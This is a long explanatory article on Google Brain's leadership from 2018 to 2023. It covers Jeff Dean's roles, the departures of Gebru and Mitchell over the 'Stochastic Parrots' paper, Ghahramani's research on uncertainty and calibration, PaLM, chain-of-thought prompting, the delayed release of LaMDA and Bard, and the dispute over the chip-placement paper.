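# The leadership of Google Brain, 2018–2023: Jeff Dean, Zoubin Ghahramani and the merger with DeepMind

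## Who ran Google Brain between 2018 and 2021?

Google Brain was Google's research team for deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which layered neural networks learn from large amounts of data. It began in 2011 as a collaboration between Google researchers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado and Stanford professor Andrew Ng. Its researchers built TensorFlow, a free software library for machine learning, and helped invent the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. These models are trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can write, answer questions and reason in text.

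Brain was part of Google Research, the company's wider research division. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was outside that division and operated separately from Brain until Google merged the two in April 2023. In *The Google Brain Team*, written on the team's behalf in January 2017, Dean (2017) described its work as both pure and applied research and named papers at the leading machine learning conferences as one important measure of its quality.

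Dean was at the top of Brain's chain of command from 2018 to 2021, while his job grew from running one team to running all of Google's AI research. Less is documented about the managers beneath him. Much of the information comes from press coverage of a dispute over a research paper in late 2020, after which Google lost both leaders of its AI ethics team and one of Brain's earliest members.

### The reorganisation of April 2018

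John Giannandrea had run both search and AI at Google for about two years when The Information reported on 2 April 2018 that the company would split the job. Ben Gomes, who had worked on search for 18 years, took over search. Dean took over AI and, according to Engadget, kept his position at Brain. A Google spokeswoman confirmed the change. Giannandrea was first reported to be staying on in a more technical role, but Search Engine Land later updated its article *Google's Ben Gomes expands role to head all of search* to report that he was going to Apple to lead machine learning and AI strategy.

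So Dean took on the larger job while still leading Brain. A month later 9to5Google (2018) described Brain as one of several teams under the AI organisation he now led. None of these reports names a successor at Brain, and O'Reilly's speaker biography from October 2019, *Jeff Dean* (2019), still lists him as the team's leader. Conference biographies can easily be out of date, so this is weak evidence of who managed Brain from day to day.

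### Google AI, Google Research and Dean's titles

Google used two overlapping names for its research in these years, Google Research and Google AI. In January 2018 Google (2018) called Brain "one part of the overall Google AI effort". On 7 May, in *Introducing Google AI*, Howard (2018) announced that the company was renaming the Google Research blog and social media accounts "Google AI", a label meant to cover all the company's advanced research. The post announced no change in reporting lines. Google Research continued as a division, and by January 2020 Dean was again using its name in his annual review of the company's research.

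The bylines of those reviews are the simplest guide to Dean's titles. In January 2017 he signed as Google Senior Fellow, on behalf of the Brain team alone. He signed *Looking Back at Google’s Research Efforts in 2018* (2019) as "Senior Fellow and Google AI Lead", on behalf of the whole research staff. By 2020 his title was senior vice president of Google Research and Health, which he used in both *Looking Back at 2019, and Forward to 2020 and Beyond* (2020) and *Looking Back at 2020, and Forward to 2021* (2021). Reporters still called him the head of Google AI well into 2021, by which they meant the same job.

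### The managers beneath Dean

Samy Bengio is the best documented of them. He was a distinguished scientist who had spent about 14 years at Google and had been among the first people to work on Brain. He managed a group of its researchers, which came to include the Ethical AI team, about a dozen people who studied the social harms of AI. Margaret Mitchell, who had moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016, formed the team in late 2017. Timnit Gebru joined as co-lead in September 2018. She was already known for a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, which showed that commercial software for detecting gender from faces was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women.

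The fullest account of the team is Simonite (2021), *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long article in Wired. Gebru and Mitchell reported to Bengio and came to see him as an ally. Soon after Gebru arrived, Dean met with her, and then with both women, about the treatment of women at Google. Afterwards, Gebru got a promotion and Dean let Mitchell change supervisors.

According to Simonite, Dean was Gebru's "boss's boss" in late 2018, with one manager between them. By November 2020 there were two. Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*, identify Bengio's manager at that time as Megan Kacholia, a vice president of engineering in Google Research. It is unclear when she became his manager. In the autumn of 2020, then, Gebru and Mitchell reported to Bengio, who reported to Kacholia. She very probably reported to Dean,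 since they decided together what to do about Gebru's paper, but this is not explicit in the coverage. Zoubin Ghahramani, who later headed Brain, had joined that September and plays no part in the published accounts of the dispute.

### The language model paper and Gebru's exit

In September 2020 some 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Nobody had invited the Ethical AI team, though two other teams working on what Google called responsible AI attended. That month Gebru proposed a paper on the ethics of such models to Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Mitchell and other colleagues joined them in writing "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?"

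The paper reviewed existing research and reported no new experiments. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), it covered the expense and environmental impact of training large models, and the racist and sexist language in training data too big for anyone to inspect. Its authors argued that the pursuit of larger models drew effort away from models that might understand language or learn from smaller, better chosen data, and that fluent machine text could easily mislead people. They cited an estimate that training BERT, a Google language model that the company was by then using in its search engine, emitted nearly as much carbon dioxide as a return flight between New York and San Francisco.

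Dean knew of the work early. In October he wrote in Gebru's glowing annual review that she should help other teams make language software consistent with Google's AI principles. When she told him about the draft, he replied that it was outside his expertise but that he would learn from reading it.

The trouble came from publication review, Google's internal approval of research papers before they may appear outside the company. Google tightened this process in 2020 by creating a new review, according to VOA Learning English's *Google Sought Greater Control over Research Writings*, which draws on Reuters. Simonite writes that the Parrots paper passed internal review easily and that the authors then submitted it to a conference. In an email to staff, printed in full in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Dean wrote that the authors shared the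 paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it went out before reviewers had responded. Dean agreed that someone had approved the submission but disputed whether that approval should have come so soon. A second group of reviewers then judged the paper unfit.

In late November, Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia also gave Bengio a document listing complaints about the paper and told him to read it aloud to Gebru and not send it. According to Gebru's memory and notes from the time, the complaints were that the paper treated its topics casually, that it was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own language models to avoid the problems described. Google later said it had kept the document from her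 because it feared she would spread the feedback around the company.

Gebru answered with six pages of questions and was again asked to withdraw the paper. On 1 December she sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise, she said, she would leave once she had made arrangements for her team. In the second, to a mailing list for women in Brain and their allies, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody was held accountable for the results.

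Kacholia replied the next day. According to Gebru's tweets, as reported in Screenshot's *Leading AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru has been fired from Google*, Kacholia declined the conditions and wrote that "we are accepting your resignation". She also wrote that the employment should end sooner than Gebru had proposed because parts of the email to the mailing list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru says that Google fired her, while Google has always said that she resigned. Both accounts are based on the same exchange, in which Gebru wrote that she would leave if Google refused her terms, and Google refused them and ended her employment immediately, while she was on holiday.

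Dean told staff on 3 December that he and Kacholia had made the final decision on the paper. He wrote that it had ignored recent research on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. Many researchers found it hard to believe that this was grounds for withdrawal. The paper had 128 references and did mention some of that research, and missing citations normally lead to a revision. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive disclosures and never for the quality of the literature review. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

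Simonite could not establish who first objected to it, or why. One Google employee told him that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf battle with the responsible AI teams that worked more closely with products. Both explanations rest mainly on the word of unnamed staff.

Bengio wrote on Facebook that he was stunned that the company had removed a member of his group without consulting him. Mitchell then led the Ethical AI team alone, under the same three managers as before.

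### The letter against Kacholia

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised a review of Gebru's departure. On 16 December the Ethical AI team sent him a six-page letter, also addressed to Dean and Kacholia. They wanted Kacholia out of their reporting line and wrote, "We have lost trust in her as a leader" (from the copy obtained by Eidelson and Bergen, 2020, *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*). They asked Google to offer Gebru a return at a higher level, and asked Dean and Kacholia to apologise to her.

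The team accused Kacholia of excluding Gebru's manager from the decision to dismiss Gebru, according to *Google staff demand exec step aside after ethicist's firing* (Dastin and Dave, 2020). The team also wanted an explanation of how Google reviewed staff papers. More than 2,600 people at Google had already signed a petition for academic freedom, and on the day of the team's letter, nine members of Congress wrote to Pichai with questions about the case.

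The reporting lines stayed the same for two months, but the team lost its remaining leader. In January Google locked Mitchell out of its network. In *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, Kahn (2021) thought this might be a prelude to firing her.

### Croak's centre, Mitchell's firing and Dean's apology

On 18 February 2021 Google put its responsible AI work under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering known for her work on internet telephony, who had been at the company for six years. Moghadam (2021), in *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google*, described her new organisation as a centre of expertise within Google Research. According to Telecompaper's *Google appoints head of new centre on responsible AI* (2021), it had ten teams, including groups working on accessibility and on fairness in health algorithms.

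This changed nearly all of the Ethical AI team's management. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, reported that Croak would answer to Dean. They also reported, from a person familiar with the matter, that Kacholia would no longer oversee the team's researchers, as the team had requested in December. The team also left Bengio's group, losing the manager who had defended its leaders. Dean, who had made the decision on the paper with Kacholia, remained at the top of the reporting line.

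Croak told staff at a meeting that month that Google wanted managers who could give the area their full attention, and that it had been only a small part of Bengio's responsibilities. This is plausible as a partial explanation, since Bengio ran a broad group of machine learning researchers and the company's work on responsible AI was spread across many teams. In Google's own interview with her, Croak described conflict in the field over whose definition of fairness or safety to use, and said she wanted a more diplomatic conversation.

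Critics objected to how Google handled the reorganisation. Silicon Republic's *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research* quotes a member of the Ethical AI team who said they were "the last to know about a massive reorganisation". Critics also worried about the team's independence. It had previously chosen its questions more freely than Google's other responsible AI groups, which had closer ties to the company's business priorities, and it now shared an organisation with several of them. Simonite thought the reforms as a whole marked the start of a more restricted period for research on the risks of AI.

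The next day, 19 February, Google fired Mitchell, leaving the team Croak had just taken over without either of the people who had built it. Google said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. She had used an automated script to search her work email for notes on what she saw as discrimination. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she had raised concerns about race and gender equity. Both accounts could be true, since a search for evidence of discrimination could also breach a security policy. Kahn predicted in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021) that the firing and the reorganisation together would deepen doubts about Google's commitment to ethical AI.

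Dean apologised on the same Friday, in a message to staff that closed the internal inquiry into Gebru's exit. He wrote that the company should have handled her departure with more sensitivity, and acknowledged that it had led some women and Black employees to doubt whether they belonged at Google. NDTV, carrying a Bloomberg report, noted that he did not apologise to Gebru directly. From then on, Google would tie executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals.

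### The promised reform of publication review

Dean's message also contained a plan for publication review. He wrote that the existing process had too many overlapping parts, especially for "sensitive" research, and that it was not always clear what counted as sensitive. He promised a single end-to-end process, with guidance on the steps required, who was accountable at each one, and Google's research goals and priorities. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) is based on a recording of a staff meeting held that day. At the meeting, Maggie Johnson, the research division's chief operating officer, said that teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risk and help its authors through review. She expected it to be in general use by the end of June.

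This met part of Gebru's December request, since authors could now see the steps of the review process and who was responsible for them. Dean did not say in his message whether Google's researchers could publish criticism of the technology in Google's own products. A Google source later told Simonite that the guidance on goals and priorities meant lawyers and product teams would be more involved in projects on sensitive or commercial subjects.

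In its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), Google reported that it had updated the review process to make it more consistent and transparent, but did not explain how. According to the same document, Croak's organisation combined dozens of research and technical teams and was growing to 200 people.

### Bengio's resignation

Bengio announced on 6 April 2021 that he was leaving, with 28 April as his last day. In his farewell email he mentioned other opportunities but not Gebru or Mitchell. Reuters' *Google AI scientist Bengio resigns after colleagues' firings* cited people familiar with the matter who said the firings had influenced his decision. The February reorganisation had already reduced his responsibilities. He joined Apple, as Giannandrea had three years earlier.

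Croak's appointment had moved one small team out of Brain. Bengio's departure left a vacancy in Brain's own management, and Ghahramani, who had joined the company seven months earlier, took on Bengio's responsibilities.

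## Who is Zoubin Ghahramani, and what did he take over?

Zoubin Ghahramani is a professor of information engineering at the University of Cambridge. His field is probabilistic machine learning, which studies how a machine can learn from data and track how uncertain its conclusions are. He joined Brain's leadership in September 2020, shortly before the dispute over Gebru's paper, and was running the whole team by June 2022.

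### From Cambridge to Google

Ghahramani was born in Moscow in 1970 to an Iranian family and grew up mostly in Madrid. He studied cognitive science and computer science at the University of Pennsylvania and wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on how the brain combines sensation and movement. He then worked in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and taught at University College London before moving to Cambridge. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 2015.

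Ghahramani entered industry in 2014, when he founded the start-up Geometric Intelligence with Gary Marcus, Douglas Bemis and Kenneth Stanley. Uber bought it two years later and turned it into Uber AI Labs. Ghahramani co-directed the labs and then became Uber's chief scientist. In May 2020, with the pandemic hurting its business, Uber announced about 6,700 job cuts and said it would wind down the labs.

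Ghahramani announced his own departure on 1 September and his move to Google soon afterwards. Yuan wrote on the AI news site Synced that Ghahramani was joining "as part of the Google Brain team leadership". Dean welcomed him on Twitter. Ghahramani kept his post at Cambridge.

### When he became head of Brain

Ghahramani's first title at Google was senior research director. He took on Bengio's responsibilities when Bengio left in April 2021, but it is hard to tell how large a group that was. In Bloomberg's story on the resignation, the version carried by Malaysia's The Star said Bengio managed "hundreds of researchers" in Brain, while Fortune's version said only that he had most recently managed "some researchers". Bengio had earlier lost the Ethical AI team, but it was too small to explain the difference.

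Taking over Bengio's group was also a smaller job than heading Brain. Ghahramani's promotion to vice president and head of the team is usually dated to 2021, which is probably right, but the evidence from the time is patchy. His staff page, Google Research's *Zoubin Ghahramani*, describes him as a vice president of research "leading Google Brain". The page is undated but mentions a prize he won in 2021 and a paper from 2022. Google also still used his old title in a set of speaker biographies that included James Manyika, a senior vice president who joined the company in 2022. The promotion may have come later than most accounts say, but more likely nobody had updated Ghahramani's biography.

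Press reports indicate that Ghahramani was leading Google Brain by June 2022, when The Stack, a technology news site, called him "director of Google Brain". That November he spoke at a Google event in New York about the company's AI research, and both Gizmodo Australia's *From Generative Images and Video to Responsible AI* (2022) and VentureBeat described him as Brain's leader. At the event he announced a plan to build a language model covering the 1,000 most widely spoken languages, which he expected to take several years. Google had already trained a speech model on more than 400 languages.

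Dean was still above him. He signed *Themes from 2021 and Beyond* (2022), his annual review, as senior vice president of Google Research.

### The team he took over

Most of Brain's staff worked in Mountain View, California, where Google has its headquarters. According to Google Research's *Google Brain Team*, an undated recruiting page, smaller groups worked in San Francisco, New York, Toronto, Montreal, London, Zurich and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Researchers set their own agendas, and the team as a whole kept a mix of projects with different time horizons and risks. They published regularly at academic conferences and released their tools as free software.

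If the page is accurate, the head of Brain did not assign most of its research topics. He would have influenced its research mainly by hiring, allocating computing resources and choosing which large projects to back. But the page is an advertisement, and it leaves out publication review.

The team's research was broad. Douglas Eck, one of its research directors, worked on language, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and how people use AI. He also helped lead PAIR, a Google group that designed tools and guidelines for people's use of AI. But most of the research on AI's social harms had moved out of Brain with the Ethical AI team before Ghahramani took over from Bengio.

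Because Google reported its research by division, it is difficult to tell how much other safety-related work Brain did in these years, for example on protecting the privacy of training data or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Dean wrote his 2022 review on behalf of everyone in Google Research, and Croak (2023), in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*, surveyed work on responsible AI across the company's research. It is also unclear whether Brain, like DeepMind, had its own unit for long-term AI safety, meaning research on how to keep much more capable future systems under control. Brain's work on reliability, Ghahramani's own subject, is much better documented.

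### Representing uncertainty

Most of Ghahramani's research starts from the idea that a learning system should represent how unsure it is. Ordinary neural networks do this poorly. Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until they fit the data well. The network then makes every prediction from that one setting of the weights, although many other settings might have fitted the data nearly as well and would have given different answers.

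The probabilistic alternative, often called Bayesian after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, is to keep many settings in play. Each gets a weight according to how plausible it is in light of the data, and the prediction is the weighted average:

p(answer | input, data) = Σ p(answer | input, setting) × p(setting | data)

Suppose a system is examining a medical scan, and three settings remain plausible, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first gives a 90% chance of disease, the second 80% and the third 10%. The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02, or 71%. A system that kept only the most plausible setting would report 90%, and a doctor would see no sign of the disagreement.

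Nobody can do this sum exactly for a network with millions of weights, and much of the field consists of ways to approximate it. Ghahramani is known for helping develop variational methods, which replace the true spread of plausible settings with a simpler one close to it. Another common approach, called an ensemble, is to train several networks separately and average their predictions. It works well but multiplies the computation needed.

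He continued this research at Google. In a 2021 paper, he and his co-authors studied deep Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction but are slow to train. They found an approximation whose average prediction has the same mathematical form as a deep neural network, so researchers can train the model as they would a network. In the paper's experiments, this approach was faster and more accurate than existing methods.

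### Calibration

Researchers judge a system's stated uncertainty by measuring its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, it is well calibrated at that level if 90 are right, and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 are.

A standard summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, its gaps are 20 points and zero, and its expected calibration error is 10 points.

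A model's confidence can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Researchers therefore also test ranking by measuring how often a model is more confident in a randomly drawn right answer than in a randomly drawn wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

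A hospital could use these measurements to let a well-calibrated system handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, treat the subject as a safety problem and describe the aim as building systems that "know what they don't know".

### Plex, a study of reliability

Ghahramani was one of 26 authors of a large study of this kind, *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022). The paper lists 21 of them under Google and five under Oxford. *Plex* objected that researchers usually tested such abilities one at a time, often with a method specialised for a single test. It aimed for one model that did well on all of them without special tuning.

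They divided reliability into three parts. A model should represent its own uncertainty, keep working on data unlike its training data, and learn new tasks from few examples. They tested these abilities with 10 types of task on 40 datasets of images and text. In one type, called selective prediction, a model could decline to answer when its uncertainty was high. In another, open set recognition, a model was given things outside the categories it had learned, such as a coyote when it had been trained only on dogs. The team built two of the datasets. One records how often people disagreed about an image's label, so that researchers can compare a model's uncertainty with human uncertainty. The other has more than 50,000 requests of the sort people type to a chatbot.

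The researchers built the models by extending two existing Google networks, one for images and one for text. They made two main changes to each. First, they added a compute-efficient form of ensemble, in which the members share most of their weights and differ only in small adjustments. Second, they added a new final layer. In the text model, this layer raised the uncertainty for inputs far from the training examples. In the image model, it allowed for some labels being less reliable than others. The largest image model had about 325 million weights and the largest text model about 880 million. The team trained image models on up to 4 billion pictures.

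The changes cut calibration error roughly in half on average across the image tests, though it was already below 2.5% on familiar kinds of image. They reduced it by about 3 percentage points on unfamiliar images, and by about the same amount on both familiar and unfamiliar text. Ranking improved with model size on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest text model was more confident in the right answer 76.4% of the time, and the largest 86.0%.

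Larger models and larger training sets improved results on most measures and raised the overall reliability score, although classical theory suggests that a bigger model might be more overconfident. The better an image model fitted its original training data, the more reliable it was on the later tests, with a correlation of about 0.98. This is some evidence in favour of the large models that Gebru, Bender and their colleagues had criticised, but Plex did not measure most of what worried them, such as prejudice in training data and environmental impact.

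Calibration was the exception, as it was only weakly related to how well a model had learned its original task. For text, the choice of method mattered more than size, and the middle-sized model with the changes was on average better calibrated than the largest one without them. Plex therefore supports Ghahramani's view that researchers need to work on uncertainty directly rather than wait for larger models.

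An important limit of the study is that in nearly all its tasks the model chose from a fixed set of labels, where its confidence in each label is easy to read off. A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so the probability it gives to any one wording is a poor measure of how likely the answer is to be true.

### The problem in 2025 and 2026

Three years after Plex, language models still often sounded certain when they were wrong, as Ivanova (2025) observed in *Estimating and Calibrating Uncertainty in LLMs*, a talk given in Cambridge. She compared methods for measuring the models' uncertainty, which trade off how well calibrated they are, how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, and how much computation they need. She also examined how calibration changes with temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is.

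Other researchers have tried to fix the problem through training. In a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, *Belief, Uncertainty, and Truth in Language Models*, Jacob Andreas of MIT argued that training models for calibration and consistency as well as accuracy can make them more factual and their stated confidence more trustworthy. Some are also studying uncertainty in AI agents, which carry out long tasks and can build one mistaken step on another. Yarin Gal, one of Plex's Oxford authors, gave an invited talk at a workshop on the subject in July 2026.

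Ghahramani, now a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, discussed uncertainty in AI again in August 2026, in the company's podcast episode "The mathematics of AI uncertainty". According to the episode notes, reproduced by the podcast directory Moon FM, current AI usually answers with complete authority even when it is wrong, and people still debate whether further progress depends partly on handling uncertainty better. The producers wrote that summary, but it fits the case he has made for three decades.

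### The Future of Compute review and AI risk

While leading Brain, Ghahramani advised the British government. In June 2022 Rishi Sunak, then chancellor, appointed him to lead a review of the country's need for "compute" over the next decade, meaning computer systems large enough for work that everyday machines can't do. He chaired a panel of five from universities and industry, and signed the review as both a Cambridge professor and a Google vice president.

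The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published on 6 March 2023, found that Britain was falling behind. In November 2022 the country had 1.3% of the world's compute capacity and none of the 25 most powerful machines. Over the previous ten years, the computing needs of the largest machine learning models had grown by a factor of 10 billion. The panel made ten recommendations, including a national body to coordinate investment and an exascale computer, capable of a billion billion calculations per second, in full operation by 2026. The panel also called for a separate resource for AI researchers by the summer of 2023 and wider access to commercial cloud computing, which Google sells, though Ghahramani's covering letter put more emphasis on public machines.

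The letter called AI "absolutely transformative" and warned against delaying investment, but did not discuss dangers from AI. The report acknowledged that compute-intensive AI applications posed new risks, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that it covered them in only one short paragraph of a long document. The think tank argued that controlling compute is a good way to regulate the most dangerous AI development, because the hardware is concentrated in few places, easy to count and hard to copy.

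Five researchers, including Whittlestone and Avin, raised the objection in a joint response. One of the five was at OpenAI. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* proposed that the government give tiered access to its machines. It also proposed that AI companies report certain training runs, and possibly need a licence for them in future.

The panel's task was to assess demand and supply, which partly explains the omission. But the panel also recommended that the government provide enough compute to train the largest AI models, which raised the question of who could use it and on what terms. The report is weak evidence of Ghahramani's views on AI risk, since five people wrote it. The subject was not new to him, as he had earlier been founding deputy director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge that studies the long-term consequences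 of AI.

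## How did Brain's leaders decide what to publish and release?

Brain's researchers published some of the most influential AI work of 2022, but Google mostly withheld the models behind it. That year Google also refused to publish a paper in which its own staff disputed a celebrated chip-design result that Dean had co-authored. The evidence about who made that decision is detailed, though much of it comes from a lawsuit. There is far less evidence about who decided when the public could use Google's chatbots.

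### PaLM and chain-of-thought prompting

In April 2022 Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, about 600 times as many as the largest text model in Plex. Narang and Chowdhery (2022) reported in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* that Google trained it on 6,144 of its own AI chips, called TPUs, the largest TPU system used for training until then. The training text came from web pages, books, Wikipedia, conversations and computer code, and 22% of it was in languages other than English. Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022) gave its size as 780 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 standard English-language tasks.

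Many teams across Google Research, including Brain, built PaLM. Narang and Chowdhery named five advisers to the project, including Dean and Eck. A training run of this size would have needed approval from senior managers, but it is unclear who gave it.

Brain's researchers had meanwhile found a simple way to get better answers from large models. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples in front of each question. Such examples normally contain only questions and answers, but the researchers added the steps in between. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the added steps show that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then followed this pattern and wrote out its own steps before answering. One question concerned a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and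 bought 6 more. The model answered 27 without the steps and 9, the correct answer, with them.

The researchers tested the method on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems for children aged 9 to 12. These were the shares of problems solved:

| Model | Answer only | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
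| LaMDA (Google's chatbot model), 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI), 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 19.7% | 63.1% |

Small models gained nothing from writing out steps, because their steps were fluent but made no sense. With a calculator to correct arithmetic errors, the largest PaLM model solved 58.6% of the problems, close to the average for children of about 60%. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on thousands of these problems.

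Wei and colleagues also used LaMDA to test why the method worked. The model's score stayed near 6% when it wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no words. It scored about the same when it gave its reasoning after the answer. This suggests that the gain came from working through the steps in words first. The researchers cautioned that written steps only suggest how a model may have reached its answer, and that fully explaining the underlying computation was still an open problem.

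The method spread quickly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a standard way of prompting. It also reports that PaLM's score rose to 70% when researchers combined the method with self-consistency, which means sampling many answers and taking the most common one. By April 2024 researchers had passed 97%, according to *Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024), so the test barely distinguished the best models any more.

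The highest score in the original study came from OpenAI's Codex. Google had not released PaLM, yet it published a technique that worked immediately on a competitor's models. Publishing such work was normal for a team that judged itself partly by its conference papers. It also meant Google gave up any head start the technique might have brought its own products.

### LaMDA and Bard

LaMDA was Brain's family of language models for conversation. Google had described an earlier chatbot, trained on 40 billion words, in January 2020. Pichai presented LaMDA at the company's developer conference in May 2021, but Google did not open it to the public. A year later, the company announced a second version and let a limited number of people try it in an app with a few set activities.

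In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that the company's LaMDA model had become sentient. Scientists largely rejected the claim, but the episode showed how convincing the model could be, even to one of Google's own employees. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had warned about this effect.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who helped build LaMDA and co-wrote its paper, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Its success set off a reorganisation of Google's AI work, and on 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain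 in March.

It is unclear who decided to hold LaMDA back. Pichai presented both LaMDA and Bard himself, so he or other senior executives above Brain probably made the decision.

There is a good case that the delay was prudent. LaMDA solved only one in seven school maths problems even when it wrote out its reasoning, and it could state a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Google also had more to lose than a start-up, since people relied on its search engine for accurate information. But Google had a capable chatbot 18 months before ChatGPT appeared. By releasing it gradually to the public, Google could have learned how people used it and where it failed, and might have kept some of the researchers it lost.

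The launch of Bard is some evidence that prudence was not the whole explanation. Google announced it ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when chatbots still made confident mistakes. Google seems to have chosen the date more because of competition than because of any new evidence that the technology was safe.

### The chip design paper

A chip's largest components, called macros, include its blocks of memory. Engineers must decide where to put each one, and a poor layout can slow the chip and increase its power use. There are far too many possible layouts to check them all.

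Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini led a project at Brain that used reinforcement learning to do this. Their system places the macros on a grid one at a time, and another program then arranges clusters of smaller components around them. The system gets a score for the finished layout:

cost = wirelength + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

Density measures how tightly packed the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the wiring is. The network gets a higher reward for a lower score, so over many attempts it learns which placements tend to work. The score is only a stand-in for the speed, power use and size of the finished design, which take much longer to calculate.

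The team posted a first version of its paper in April 2020, with Dean as the most senior author, and *Nature* published a later version in June 2021. In the *Nature* version, the team reported that its method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human engineers on every key measure.

Some Google staff already doubted this. Satrajit Chatterjee was a senior engineering manager in another part of Google Research, and his job included judging whether Google could sell the method. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) gives the most detailed account of events inside the company, but it presents only his side of a lawsuit.

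According to the complaint, Chatterjee's team compared the method with commercial software and with simulated annealing. Simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s, makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with some that don't, so that it doesn't get stuck too early. In October 2020 Chatterjee told Dean that simulated annealing reliably did better than reinforcement learning. The next month he sent a memo to several managers, including Kacholia and Bengio. Bengio accused him of undermining colleagues behind their backs. Kacholia endorsed a reply from Eli Collins, another vice president, who saw no cheating and thought the researchers were excited about early results and had perhaps hyped them.

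Chatterjee alleges that Google submitted the chip paper to *Nature* that same month without its usual publication review. If so, Google skipped the review for one of Dean's papers in the month Kacholia told Gebru to withdraw hers, partly over the review process. The cases differed somewhat, since the first version of the chip paper had been public since April.

In April 2021 Google gave Chatterjee a written warning for what it called "uncredible" claims of fraud and academic misconduct. He says he had extensive evidence.

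### "Stronger Baselines" and Chatterjee's firing

After *Nature* published the paper, Chatterjee and several colleagues wrote a rebuttal with outside scientists, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement". They reported that RePlAce, an academic program, produced layouts with 26% better wirelength than Google's method while using about 100,000 times less computation. They also found that six hours of simulated annealing beat Google's system, even when that system had 48 hours of training on the same chip blocks and six more hours of fine-tuning.

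In November 2021, the authors asked for permission to publish. Dean had promised a single, clearer review process that February, but their draft went to a special committee. Jay Yagnik, a vice president who reported to Dean, set up the committee, and its chairman, Jon Orwant, also worked under Dean. Chatterjee objected that the committee was not independent of Dean, whose paper was in dispute.

The committee rejected the draft in early 2022. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) call the committee independent and quote its finding that the experiments did not support the draft's conclusions. They say that they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better results for their method than the draft reported, and that another Google team had reproduced the original results. These could be sound scientific reasons for rejecting the draft, but the committee's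 place in the hierarchy was a weakness that Google could have avoided by asking outside experts to decide.

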